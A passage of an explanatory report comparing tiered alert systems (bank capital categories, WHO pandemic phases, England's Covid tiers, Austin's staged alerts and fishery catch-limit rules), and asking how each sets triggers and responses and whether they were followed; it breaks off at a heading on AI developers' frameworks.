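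This kind of delay may have been expensive. Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, compared the actual closures of 433 banks between 2007 and 2014 with hypothetical earlier ones. They estimate that waiting accounted for up to $18.5 billion, or 37 percent, of the total cost. They recommend that regulators make banks write down bad assets sooner.

Supervisors often knew about the problems. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Most banks that became undercapitalized were already under a formal order, but reviews of individual failures often concluded that regulators had waited to act until the bank's finances were deteriorating. As in the 1980s, examiners found it hard to demand changes while a bank was still profitable. Section 39 was meant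 for these cases, but regulators rarely used it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, used it to require plans from 21 institutions between January 2006 and March 2010, while the FDIC used it only twice. Regulators said their other powers were quicker and more flexible.

The strongest defense of PCA is that it backed up this discretionary supervision. It stopped weak banks from paying dividends and from using brokered deposits to gamble on rapid growth, and it ended the long delays of the 1980s. The Comptroller of the Currency also thought it had contributed to the absence of bank failures between June 2004 and February 2007, although the economy was strong then. An earlier trigger would impose expensive measures on some banks that were never going to fail. Even so, 23 of the 29 specialists GAO surveyed wanted to change the system, preferably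 by adjusting the categories for a bank's risks, raising the thresholds or adding a trigger that did not depend on capital.

### Changes since the crisis

New capital rules raised some thresholds for FDIC-supervised banks on January 1, 2015, according to the FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2018). A well capitalized bank now needs a tier 1 risk-based ratio of 8 percent instead of 6 percent, and must also meet a new common equity test. The thresholds for the leverage ratio and for critical undercapitalization did not change.

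Higher thresholds help little if the capital figure leaves out a loss. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after a depositor run, and its capital ratios had given no early warning. According to a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the bank held more bonds than loans and carried the bonds at regulatory accounting values, which did not move with the market.

Suppose the invented bank has no bad loans, but rising interest rates reduce the market value of its $250 million in bonds by 16 percent, or $40 million. If accounting rules let it keep the bonds on its books at their old value, it still reports a risk-based ratio of 10.7 percent and counts as well capitalized. If its depositors then ask for their money and it has to sell all the bonds, it loses half of its capital. The ratio falls to 5.3 percent, and the bank becomes significantly undercapitalized without passing through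 the categories in between.

Regulators amended the categories for national banks again in December 2025, but the four main thresholds for a well capitalized bank are the same as those in the 2019 Code of Federal Regulations for FDIC-supervised banks. The July 2026 text still sorts banks by capital alone. A regulator may treat a bank as if it were one category lower because of unsafe practices, but only after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Between January 2006 and March 2010, the OCC used that power twice and the other regulators never used it.

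## What did pandemic alert levels require at each stage, and what happened when they were raised?

Some pandemic alert levels are informing levels, which describe a danger and leave the response open. Others are binding levels, which change what people must or may not do as soon as an authority announces them, much as US law imposes new restrictions on a bank when it falls into a lower capital category. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, mostly issues informing levels because it advises its member countries and cannot give them orders. National governments can issue binding levels. In late 2020, an area's alert level in England determined whether its pubs could open.

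### The six influenza phases of 2009

WHO introduced pandemic phases for influenza in 1999 and revised them twice in the following decade. The version in force during the 2009 pandemic appears in WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (2009).

| Phase | Trigger | What WHO asked of governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No influenza virus circulating in animals is known to have infected people | Write, rehearse and revise a national pandemic plan |
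| 2 | An animal virus has infected people | As in phase 1 |
| 3 | The virus causes scattered cases or small clusters in people, but does not spread well enough between them to sustain outbreaks | As in phase 1 |
| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Affected countries try to contain it; others get ready |
| 5 | It causes sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions | Affected countries carry out their plans; others prepare for its imminent arrival |
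| 6 | It also causes sustained outbreaks in a country in another region | As in phase 5 |

Every trigger is based on where the virus is and how it spreads, regardless of how ill it makes people. A virus that caused mild illness in three countries could therefore meet the definition of phase 6. WHO planned to grade severity separately as mild, intermediate or severe, but cautioned countries about tying national measures directly to a global grade.

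Most of the responses were too general to count as specified. In phases 5 and 6, WHO asked affected countries to use "individual, societal, and pharmaceutical measures" and to declare a state of emergency if they needed one. Some preparatory tasks were more exact, such as the requirement that each country have a plan for getting vaccine to its distribution points within seven days of receiving it. An outsider could check whether that plan existed, but not whether a country had done enough in phase 6. WHO described the phases as a planning tool that corresponded only loosely to the risk of a pandemic.

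### H1N1 and the declaration of phase 6

A new H1N1 influenza virus, widely known as swine flu, was detected in April 2009. WHO declared phase 4 on April 27, phase 5 two days later, and phase 6 on June 11. The physician Harvey Fineberg chaired the committee that later reviewed the response. Its report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), concluded that containment had never really been feasible, because the virus reached several countries within days. Containment was the only response that distinguished phase 4 from the phases before and after it, so declaring phase 4 achieved little.

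Phase 6 had no legal force of its own, but some governments had signed advance contracts with vaccine manufacturers that took effect when WHO declared it. This made an informing level binding for those governments. The contracts made sense because vaccine takes months to produce, and a government that waits for proof of severity may receive it too late. But the trigger depended only on how far the virus had spread, not on how dangerous it was, so these governments were committed to buying vaccine even though the vast majority of people who caught H1N1 did not need hospital treatment.

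The pandemic turned out milder than expected, and some member countries asked whether the declaration had unduly enriched drug companies, according to IP-Watch (2011). Fineberg's committee found no evidence of malfeasance, but it did find that WHO had invited suspicion. A page on WHO's website had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition depended only on spread. WHO also changed some online documents without notice or explanation and kept the names of its emergency advisers secret for months.

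The committee's more basic complaint was that the phases were needlessly complex because there were more stages than distinct responses. It thought the phases were more useful for planning than for managing a pandemic, and it wanted a consistent measure of severity. It praised other parts of the response, including the delivery of more than 3 million courses of antiviral drugs to 72 countries.

An alert level that merely informs is useful only if someone can act on it, and many governments could not. Of the 194 countries and other parties to the international health rules, 128 answered a WHO questionnaire about their progress in building the required abilities to detect and respond to outbreaks. Only 58 percent of the respondents had national plans to develop these abilities, and as few as 10 percent had fully established them. The committee concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a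 severe pandemic.

In 2013, WHO replaced the six phases with four looser ones: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. The new phases describe the global situation as an average across countries, and WHO (2013) said that each government should act on its own circumstances. During the alert phase, one country might be responding fully to an outbreak while another is still preparing. WHO (2017) calls this "uncoupling global phases from national actions". It removes the pressure on every country to respond in the same way to a mild pandemic, but it also means that no government is required to act when WHO announces the pandemic phase.

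### International emergencies

WHO has a second kind of alert, which covers influenza and other diseases and had no grades for most of its history. Under the International Health Regulations, a legal agreement with 197 parties, WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The director-general consults the affected country and a committee of experts before deciding whether to declare an emergency. H1N1 was the first such emergency.

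After a declaration, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travelers or isolating patients. The regulations define these as non-binding advice, and they lapse after three months unless WHO extends them. Several of countries' main legal duties apply before any declaration. For example, countries must build the capacity to detect outbreaks and notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. Fineberg's committee considered the lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural weakness of the regulations. A country that imposed stricter travel or trade measures than WHO recommended had to explain why, but faced no legal consequences if it failed to explain.

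Amendments that took effect on September 19, 2025, added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. To qualify, an international emergency must come from a communicable disease and meet four further conditions:

- The disease has spread widely within and between several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
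- It requires rapid, fair and stronger international action that involves the whole of government and society.

This definition takes account of the harm a disease does, which the triggers for the 2009 phases did not. But under the regulations, declaring a pandemic emergency does not oblige governments to close anything or restrict anyone. Countries undertake to help each other and WHO on request, including with access to vaccines and other health products, as far as their own laws and resources allow, but this duty applies in any international emergency. Under the separate Pandemic Agreement, the same declarations trigger duties for countries that join it.

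Member countries added a step at the top of the alert system. They rejected a proposal for one at the bottom, an "early action alert" for events that needed WHO's advice but fell short of an international emergency. Eleven countries, including the United States, Argentina and Italy, rejected the 2024 amendments. The amendments took effect a year later for a few others, which had objected to an earlier change that shortened the timetable for amendments.

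### England's tiers

The government announced three tiers for England on October 12, 2020, and they took effect two days later. Each tier added to the measures of the one below. The tiers were legal restrictions, according to *The Effect of COVID-19 Restrictions on Routine Activities and Online Crime*, although the government advised people to avoid unnecessary journeys rather than requiring it.

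| Tier | Main restrictions in October 2020 | Main restrictions in December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Groups of at most six people; pubs and restaurants close at 10 p.m. | Similar, with minor changes |
| 2 | No meeting other households indoors | Pubs open only if they serve substantial meals |
| 3 | No meeting other households in private gardens; pubs open only if they serve substantial meals | Pubs and restaurants closed except for takeaway |
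| 4 | Did not exist | Stay at home except for purposes such as essential shopping, exercise and work that cannot be done from home; non-essential shops closed |

These responses were specific enough to check, since anyone could see whether a pub was open. The triggers were less definite. The government considered infection levels and growth, the ages of those infected and local hospital capacity, as *Is a tiered restrictions system an effective intervention for COVID-19 control?* describes.

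By the end of October, all the major northern cities were in tier 3, according to *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*. Infections kept rising in every region, and a national lockdown replaced the tiers on November 5, 22 days after they began. The tiers returned in early December. On December 19, according to *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England*, the government announced tier 4 for parts of the southeast, where cases were rising and a new variant, later named Alpha, was spreading. A third national lockdown began on January 5, 2021, this time with schools and universities closed.

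### Did the tiers work?

Two studies estimated the effect of the October tiers on R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

Davies, Barnard and colleagues (2021), in *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*, built a model of transmission in seven regions of England and fitted it to data on infections, hospital patients and deaths. Because hospital admissions and deaths respond slowly to new restrictions, they used smartphone location data to measure how much less people moved around under each tier, and a survey of daily contacts to estimate how that change affected transmission.

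In *Modelling the impact of the tier system on SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, Laydon, Mishra and colleagues (2021) estimated R each week in 310 local authorities from cases, deaths and antibody surveys, then compared it with the restrictions in force. Three weeks of tiers provided little data, so they went back to July 1 and sorted earlier local restrictions into the tiers they most resembled. They also included a nationwide trend in their model to avoid attributing changes that were happening everywhere to the tiers.

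| Measure | Reduction in R, Davies and colleagues | Reduction in R, Laydon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Not estimated | None beyond the national trend |
| Tier 2 | 2% | 6% |
| Tier 3 | 10% | 23% |
| November lockdown, schools open | 22% | Not estimated |

The two sets of estimates have different baselines, which may explain part of the gap. Davies and colleagues measured the change from just before each measure began, when some areas already had local restrictions. Tier 1 measures may still have been useful, although the tier's estimated effect was negligible. A limit of six people per gathering had already applied since September, so the effect of that limit was probably part of the national trend.

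The day before the tiers began, R averaged 1.3. Laydon and colleagues estimated that tier 2 would reduce this to about 1.22 and tier 3 to about 1.0, so the epidemic would still have grown in an average tier 2 area, and tier 3 would have done little more than stop the growth. By late October R had fallen to about 1.1, which made tier 3 more useful. If every local authority had been in tier 3 when the November lockdown began, an estimated 93 percent would have had R below 1, compared with the 29 percent that did. The study found an association but could not prove that the tiers caused the reductions in R, and its model assumed that tiers could not increase transmission.

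Davies and colleagues also projected 58,500 deaths from October 2020 through March 2021 with neither tiers nor a lockdown, 48,600 with tiers alone, and 36,800 with tiers and a four-week lockdown like the one in Wales. These projections came before the Alpha variant, so they are a better guide to the relative strength of the measures than to the number of deaths.

Later studies could compare areas in different tiers directly. *Evaluating the impacts of tiered restrictions introduced in England* (Zhang, Owen and colleagues, 2022) compared tier 3 neighborhoods with a weighted mix of tier 2 neighborhoods that had similar populations and the same earlier trend in infections. Over four weeks, tier 3 areas had 14 percent fewer infections in October, and 20 percent fewer in December, than expected under tier 2. *Impact of tiered restrictions in December 2020 on COVID-19 hospitalisations in England*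 (Zhang, Hungerford and colleagues, 2025) used the same method and found 17 percent fewer hospital admissions, a reduction of about 8,200. Admissions in tier 3 areas still rose until mid-January, but more slowly.

The tiers therefore reduced harm without controlling the epidemic. England's government did put them into effect, and the top tier covered 23 million people in December. But the lower tiers were too weak for the danger they were supposed to handle, and a faster-spreading variant then made them even less adequate. Italy's color-coded system, which used 21 indicators, shows that tiers can be stronger. R fell below 1 in all of its tiers, and it fell further in the stricter ones.

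### How Austin chose its thresholds

Many governments set their Covid-19 thresholds without publishing a detailed rationale. Austin, Texas, had a more systematic method. Yang, Sürer and colleagues worked with the city to find thresholds that would protect hospitals with the least social and economic harm, as they describe in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (2021).

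1. They chose what to measure. Case counts depend on how many people get tested, and deaths come weeks after infection. The researchers used new Covid-19 hospital admissions per day, averaged over seven days.

2. They set a limit. Intensive care beds were likely to run out before ordinary beds, so the policy had to provide at least a 95 percent chance that Covid-19 patients would never need more than the 331 intensive care beds available to them.

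3. They defined four stages and used local hospital data to estimate how much each would reduce transmission. The mildest, blue, recommended masks and distancing and reduced transmission by about 51 percent from its unrestricted level. Yellow limited indoor dining, orange stopped it, and red was a stay-at-home order that reduced transmission by about 78 percent.

4. They gave each stage a cost. A day in blue cost 1 unit, and each stricter stage cost ten times as much as the one before, so a day in red cost 1,000 units. On this scale, two weeks in red cost as much as 20 weeks in orange.

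5. They simulated a year of the epidemic 300 times, with random variation in how the disease spread. In each simulation, the city changed stage whenever admissions crossed a threshold, but stayed in each stage for at least two weeks. A computer searched for the thresholds with the lowest average cost that still kept intensive care within capacity in at least 95 percent of simulations.

6. They tested the chosen thresholds on 300 new simulations, because thresholds can look better than they are on the simulations used to select them.

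The search put the thresholds at 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. The researchers compared this policy with four alternatives.

| Policy | Trigger for red | Median days in red | Chance of exceeding intensive care capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, optimized for intensive care | More than 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages (yellow and red), optimized for intensive care | More than 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
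| Four stages, optimized for all hospital beds | More than 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| Thresholds from France's system | Covid-19 patients in more than 60% of intensive care beds | 39 | 38% |
| Thresholds from the Harvard Global Health Institute | More than 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

Comparing the first two rows tests whether moderate measures can replace drastic ones. With only yellow and red available, the simulated city would spend an expected 65 days under a stay-at-home order. Adding blue and orange would reduce that to 14 days and hardly change the risk to hospitals.

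The French thresholds led to more lockdown and a much higher risk of hospital overflow than the best policy. Intensive care occupancy is a late signal, as bank capital is, because many of the next patients are already infected by the time the beds fill up.

The ranking depends partly on the goal and costs that the researchers chose. Harvard's thresholds were criteria for reopening schools and businesses, so they were probably stricter than a policy meant only to keep hospitals from overflowing. The tenfold increase in cost from one stage to the next is also a judgment. If a day in red cost only twice as much as a day in orange, the search might have selected short lockdowns over long periods of moderate restrictions.

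### What happened in Austin

Austin introduced its staged system in May 2020. That October, its hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care beds available for Covid-19 patients from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other conditions and too few staff. The researchers repeated the analysis and found that the city should enter orange and red earlier. Austin moved to red on December 23, and the number of Covid-19 patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on January 12, 2021.

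The city stayed in red for 48 days, compared with two weeks in the median simulation, although that simulation had assumed the larger capacity. By March 22, Travis County, which includes Austin, had reported 73 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 in the county that includes Houston. Yang and colleagues attribute some of the county's lower death rate to the alert system, but they do not adjust for differences in wealth, age or behavior. Stephen Adler, Austin's mayor at the time, co-wrote the paper.

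### Informing, binding and being able to check

Austin's system falls between the two kinds of level. Its health department published the stages as "risk-based guidelines", and the city had to keep them consistent with the state's reopening orders. Its thresholds were far more precise than England's, but the results depended heavily on whether people chose to comply.

Compliance affects how well binding levels work, too. England's November lockdown had rules similar to those in Wales, but Davies and colleagues found that it changed behavior less. They estimated that it reduced R by 22 percent, about two-thirds of the 32 percent they estimated for a lockdown as effective as the Welsh one with schools open.

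An authority can raise a level that only informs early and with little risk to itself, and each country or city can then respond in a way that suits it. This advantage shrinks once others attach consequences to the level, as governments did in their vaccine contracts. WHO then had to defend a statement about where a virus had spread as if it had been a decision to spend money.

The systems also differ in what an outsider can check. WHO's 2009 phases had fairly definite triggers but vague responses, so anyone could see when phase 6 was due but not whether a government had responded adequately. England's tiers had definite responses but no fixed thresholds. Anyone could see that the pubs in a tier 3 city had closed, but it was hard to show that the government should have closed them a week earlier. The US bank rule specifies both triggers and responses, so auditors could count how many banks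 regulators had closed within 90 days.

Austin came close to specifying both, but it had to be able to change its thresholds. When the researchers recommended stricter ones in October 2020, the city delayed announcing them because it feared undermining public trust. It waited until admissions began to rise, but left enough time to build support before reaching the new triggers. Until the announcement, the published thresholds were ones that the city already planned to replace.

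## How do fishing limits shrink as a stock declines, and are they followed near zero?

A catch limit can be any number of tonnes, so a fishery manager can tighten it gradually instead of moving between a few fixed stages. Harvest control rules make this possible by using an estimate of the stock to set a limit on fishing. Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) compares adopting one to agreeing on the rules of a game before anyone plays. Some of these rules lower the limit gradually as the stock declines, but several also cut it suddenly to zero, and governments have not always accepted that cut.

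### Measuring a stock and the pressure on it

Spawning biomass is the total weight of the fish in a stock that are old enough to breed, although some assessments count only females. Scientists estimate it from survey catches, fishing records, and the sizes and ages of the fish. They often compare it with unfished biomass, the amount they would expect if nobody fished. B40 means 40 percent of unfished biomass, and B20 means 20 percent.

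Fishing mortality, or F, is the rate at which fishing kills fish. It works somewhat like continuously compounded interest, so if F is 0.54 and nothing else kills any fish, fishing removes about 42 percent of the fish exposed to it in a year.

A target reference point is a stock size or fishing rate that managers aim for, and a limit reference point is one they want to avoid. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body that advises governments around the North Atlantic, uses FMSY as a target. This is the fishing mortality that should give the largest catch a stock can sustain. One of its limits is Blim, the spawning biomass below which a stock will probably produce fewer young.

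### Constant rules, steps and ramps

The simplest rule allows the same catch every year. A constant-rate rule allows the same share of the stock, so the catch falls as the fish become scarcer. A step rule changes that share abruptly at set stock sizes. A ramp reduces the share continuously as the stock declines, so the catch falls both because there are fewer fish and because the fleet is allowed to take a smaller share of them.

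Suppose a stock has a target size of 40,000 tonnes, and the fleet catches 18 percent of it, or 7,200 tonnes, in a normal year. Five bad years follow in which births and growth only replace natural deaths, so the stock shrinks by a tonne for every tonne caught. The step rule in this example closes the fishery if the stock starts the year below 20,000 tonnes. The ramp uses a formula from Alaska, explained below.

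| Rule | Catch in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Stock left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant catch | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 | 4,000 |
| Constant rate | 7,200 | 5,900 | 4,800 | 4,000 | 3,300 | 14,800 |
| Step | 7,200 | 5,900 | 4,800 | 4,000 | 0 | 18,100 |
| Ramp | 7,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 | 2,600 | 2,100 | 19,900 |

The constant catch nearly wipes out the stock. The step and the ramp leave similar amounts of fish, but the step rule cuts the fleet's catch from 4,000 tonnes to zero all at once. Under the ramp, the catch falls by 2,400 tonnes in the second year and by less each year after that, and the fleet is still fishing in the fifth year.

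The ramp also leaves less to gain from disputing the estimate. Lowering the estimate from 20,000 to 19,900 tonnes reduces the fleet's catch by less than 20 tonnes, compared with 3,600 tonnes under the step rule.

Research on fisheries generally favors rules that respond to the size of the stock. A team led by Chris Free reviewed the rules for more than 500 US fisheries and recommended ramps, according to a news release from UC Santa Barbara (2022). The team said managers too often allow a fixed percentage of a stock to be caught whatever its condition. *Harvest strategies for climate-resilient fisheries* (2021) compared several kinds of rule on example populations whose productivity changed with the climate. Rules that linked fishing to biomass partly made up for these changes without being adjusted. They did nearly as well as the best policy the researchers could calculate, except when productivity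 was low.

That exception matters because a stock near collapse often has low productivity. The best policy also depended heavily on how much risk the manager would accept, so the study does not identify one ramp as best for everyone.

### Three formulas

The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fishing off the US West Coast, has a formula called the 40-10 rule. The council's *Harvest specifications impact analysis for 2027-28 biennium* (2026) lists three figures for each groundfish stock: an overfishing limit, an acceptable biological catch and an annual catch limit. The 40-10 rule lowers the annual catch limit once the stock falls below B40:

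Catch limit = A × (B40 / B) × (B − B10) / (B40 − B10)

B is the current spawning biomass, and A is the acceptable biological catch for a stock of that size. At 20 percent of unfished biomass, the formula allows two-thirds of A. At 15 percent it allows 44 percent of A, and at 10 percent it allows no catch.

ICES reduces fishing mortality instead of the catch. Stockholm University's *ICES headline advice does not suffice for sustainable fisheries* sets out the rule. When spawning biomass (SSB) is at or above a level called MSY Btrigger, ICES advises fishing at FMSY. Below that level, the advice is:

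F = FMSY × SSB / MSY Btrigger

A stock at 80 percent of the trigger therefore gets 80 percent of FMSY. If this reduction is too small to bring the stock above Blim in the short term, ICES looks for a catch that would give the stock a 50 percent chance of being above Blim at the end of the forecast year. If no such catch exists, or if the forecast is too sensitive to its assumptions, ICES advises zero catch.

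The fishing limit can drop to zero well before the formula alone would bring it there. For many stocks, ICES sets the trigger, the stock size below which the limit starts to shrink, at about 1.4 times Blim. The formula alone would still allow 71 percent of FMSY at Blim, so a stock that falls slightly below Blim can go from fairly heavy fishing to none.

The third formula comes from the North Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fishing in federal waters off Alaska. For stocks such as Pacific cod, the highest fishing mortality that the council may allow below B40 is:

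F = Ftarget × (B/B40 − 0.05) / 0.95

The formula gives the full target rate when the stock is at B40. The rate reaches zero when the stock is at 5 percent of B40, which is 2 percent of unfished biomass. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council derived this cutoff by taking 10 percent of half the biomass that gives the maximum sustainable yield, and its scientists can choose a different value for a particular stock.

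When a stock is at half of B40, the allowed fishing rate is (0.5 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 47 percent, of the target rate. The table shows the catch at this and two other stock levels for a fleet that could catch 50,000 tonnes at B40. It assumes that catch is proportional to fishing mortality multiplied by biomass, which is roughly true.

| Stock as a share of B40 | Share of target fishing mortality allowed | Catch at the full target rate | Catch under the ramp | Catch given up because of the ramp |
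|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 74% | 37,500 tonnes | 27,600 tonnes | 9,900 tonnes |
| 50% | 47% | 25,000 tonnes | 11,800 tonnes | 13,200 tonnes |
| 25% | 21% | 12,500 tonnes | 2,600 tonnes | 9,900 tonnes |

At 25 percent of B40, the fleet has lost about 95 percent of its normal catch, but most of that loss would have happened without the ramp because there are so few fish. The reduction caused by the ramp itself is largest in the middle of the ramp, at about a quarter of the normal catch, and then shrinks. A crew that can no longer pay for its boat may not feel that it has shrunk, but a manager who abandoned the ramp at 25 percent of B40 could give the fleet back only 9,900 tonnes a year, and probably not for long.

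### The floor under Alaska's cod ramp

The fishing rate allowed for Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska moved more than halfway down this ramp after a marine heatwave from 2014 to 2016. *Assessment of the Pacific cod stock in the Gulf of Alaska* (Barbeaux, Aydin and colleagues, 2019) estimated female spawning biomass at about 113,800 tonnes for 2014 and 32,958 tonnes for 2020. The 2020 figure was 44 percent of B40, which was 75,112 tonnes. The formula therefore allowed 41 percent of the target rate of 0.54, or an F of about 0.22, which meant a catch of 14,621 tonnes.

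Another rule, set by federal regulations, overrode the result. It prohibits directed fishing for cod, meaning trips that target it, if scientists project spawning biomass below 20 percent of the unfished level. The estimate for 2020 was 17.6 percent. The rule is meant to leave enough food for endangered Steller sea lions, according to KTOO's *Extremely low cod numbers lead feds to close the Gulf of Alaska*.

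At 20 percent of unfished biomass, which is half of B40, the ramp still allows 47 percent of the target rate. Under the combined rule, the allowed rate therefore falls gradually until the stock reaches that level, then drops abruptly below it.

The government closed the fishery quickly. The final data arrived on December 6, 2019, an official signed the order on December 17, and it took effect on January 1. The National Marine Fisheries Service skipped the usual public comment period, saying in *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska* (2019) that it would delay the closure. The federal fishery had never before closed because of a low stock.

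Some cod fishing continued within three miles of shore, in waters that Alaska controls. The state set a 2020 limit there of 5.59 million pounds, or about 2,500 tonnes, according to SeafoodNews' *ADF&G Opens 2020 State-Water Cod Fisheries in Gulf of Alaska*. Vessels fishing for other species in federal waters could also keep limited amounts of cod. Barbeaux and colleagues had assumed a total catch of 6,300 tonnes from these sources, 43 percent of what the ramp alone would have allowed.

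Managers had tried to avoid the floor. In both 2018 and 2019, scientists recommended limits below the maximum, hoping to keep the stock above 20 percent. For 2019 they chose 17,000 tonnes instead of 19,665, and the stock was then projected to be only about 300 tonnes of spawning fish above the floor in 2020. The sharp cutoff encouraged caution here, though it could also have tempted a manager to look for a more optimistic estimate. The new assessment left little room for that, because each of its models would have closed the fishery.

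It also showed that the stock had probably been below the floor since 2018, so with better information the fishery would have closed two years earlier. Total catches had stayed within the scientists' recommended maximum every year since 1997. Yet in hindsight, fishing mortality had been higher than the ramp allowed from 2005 through 2011 and from 2015 through 2017. People had followed the rule, but the stock estimates they used were too high, much as weak banks passed their capital tests before they had recognized their losses.

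By the time of the closure, the fleet had less to lose. Its quota had fallen by 80 percent in 2018 and by another 5 percent in 2019, according to SeafoodSource's *The Blob returns*. The closure was also short. NOAA Fisheries (2020) announced that directed fishing would resume on January 1, 2021, with 15,832 tonnes available in the western and central Gulf. The law left officials little choice about closing the fishery, but the earlier cuts and the short closure probably made the decision easier to accept.

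### Zero-catch advice for North Sea cod

ICES can only advise on fishing limits. The United Kingdom, the European Union and Norway negotiate the actual limit each year for cod in the North Sea and neighboring waters. This stock, known as Northern Shelf cod, consists of a northwestern substock, a southern substock and the Viking substock, which spawns in the northeast. The substocks separate to spawn and mix for the rest of the year.

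ICES had suggested a North Sea cod catch of about 15,000 tonnes for 2025, according to The Independent. It advised zero for 2026. Fry Magazine's *ICES recommends zero catch for North Sea cod in 2026* reports that the southern substock was so depleted that ICES expected any catch to leave it below Blim. ICES could not say reliably where and when the three substocks overlapped, so it extended the zero-catch advice to all of them.

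It also offered a less cautious option. If governments applied the extra precaution only to the southern substock, they could allow 8,670 tonnes of northwestern cod, 3,610 tonnes of Viking cod and no southern cod, for a total of 12,280 tonnes.

The three parties agreed on 14,034 tonnes, 14 percent more than the less cautious option. According to their agreed record, published by the Scottish Government as *European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom*, the figure combines zero catch for the southern substock with ICES scenarios for fishing the other two at FMSY. The extra 1,754 tonnes apparently come from using the full FMSY without the reduction the ICES ramp requires when a stock is below its trigger.

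### The case for fishing anyway

Fishing groups objected first to the science. Fish Focus argued that the two northern substocks were healthy and that ICES was advising zero catch for them because of the southern one. The Shetland Fishermen's Association wanted to keep the 2025 limit and complained of delays and technical errors in the ICES advice. Governments did not go that far, but also said it was hard to turn advice about three mixing substocks into limits for four management areas. In an update, ICES (2026) accepted part of this criticism, acknowledging that it was impossible to manage the substocks separately without real-time genetic data. It also described a team it had set up in September 2025 to improve the assessment.

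A zero limit is difficult in mixed fisheries, even when everyone accepts the science, because nets set for haddock or whiting also catch cod. If crews had to stop fishing as soon as they caught any cod, a zero limit for cod would close the haddock and whiting fisheries too. If they could carry on, they would throw dead cod overboard. Governments therefore often need a second figure for unavoidable catch. ICES's *Latest Advice* includes work requested by the EU on catch scenarios for stocks with a zero limit, including cod in the Irish Sea.

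Catch limits near zero threaten livelihoods too. For 2026, ICES also advised zero catch for cod, haddock, whiting and herring in the Celtic Sea, and it warned of "serious consequences" for fishing communities, according to Baird Maritime's *ICES advises "zero-catch" for key Celtic Sea stocks amid major decline*. A minister who follows such advice causes an immediate loss for people who know who is responsible, while the benefit comes years later and depends on how many young fish survive.

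Besides setting the quota, the three parties created or extended seasonal closures on spawning grounds. The EU also raised the maximum size of its temporary closures around young fish from 50 to 225 square nautical miles in most areas. In the central and southern North Sea, the UK limited its vessels to 250 tonnes of cod and the EU limited its own to 1,500 tonnes. In the eastern English Channel, both allowed cod only as bycatch, meaning fish caught while targeting something else.

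These arguments justify a limit above zero, but they are weaker support for one as high as 14,034 tonnes. The mixed-fishery argument supports an allowance for unavoidable catches, but according to SeafoodSource's *Norway, EU, UK agree to cut quotas in North Sea*, the parties chose to preserve a cod fishery. The separate limits are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the total reflects zero for the southern substock. They allowed 1,750 tonnes in the central and southern North Sea and 650 in the eastern Channel, both areas where the southern substock lives, though some of that cod may belong to the other two substocks.

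### What happened next

Catches seem to have gone well beyond the agreed limit. In October 2026, *Gjev todelt kvoteråd om nordsjøtorsk også i år* (2026), a notice from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, put the expected catch for the year at 21,131 tonnes, including 3,791 tonnes of discards. That is 51 percent above the quota, or 24 percent above without the discards.

ICES again advised zero catch for 2027, with a less cautious option of 8,574 tonnes. The northwestern substock, which had received most of the 2026 allowance, was now below Blim, as was the southern one, and the Viking substock was below its precautionary level. This weakens the argument that the northern fish were healthy enough to keep catching. It does not prove that the 2026 quota caused the decline, because ICES had planned to base the new advice on its revised assessment, so some of the change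 may come from the method.

*Scientists again advise zero cod catch in UK waters* (Cahill, 2026) reports that 29 scientists wrote to the UK government as talks on the 2027 limits began, urging it to follow the advice. ICES had also repeated its zero-catch advice for cod in the Irish Sea, Celtic Sea and English Channel. It estimated that as little as 133 tonnes of breeding cod remained in the western Channel and southern Celtic Seas.

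Governments have been stricter in the Baltic. For 2027, EU ministers set cod limits only for bycatch and kept a ban on recreational cod fishing, according to B.T.'s *EU-aftale vil opretholde forbud mod at lystfiskere fanger torsk* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026) reports that here too ministers considered social and economic effects alongside the science, and that they raised the limit for central Baltic herring by 71 percent, still less than scientists had recommended. Renewing tight cod limits is easier than introducing them, and growth in other stocks gave some crews something else to catch.

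The Baltic and Alaskan cases suggest that governments can stop fishing for cod as long as they allow for bycatch. It is unclear how much this depends on legal force, because Alaska and the North Sea also differed in other ways. Alaska had a binding rule, a single federal agency to apply it and a fishery that had already lost most of its quota. The North Sea had non-binding advice, three negotiating parties and a sudden fall from 15,000 tonnes to zero.

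## What do AI developers' frameworks require at each level?

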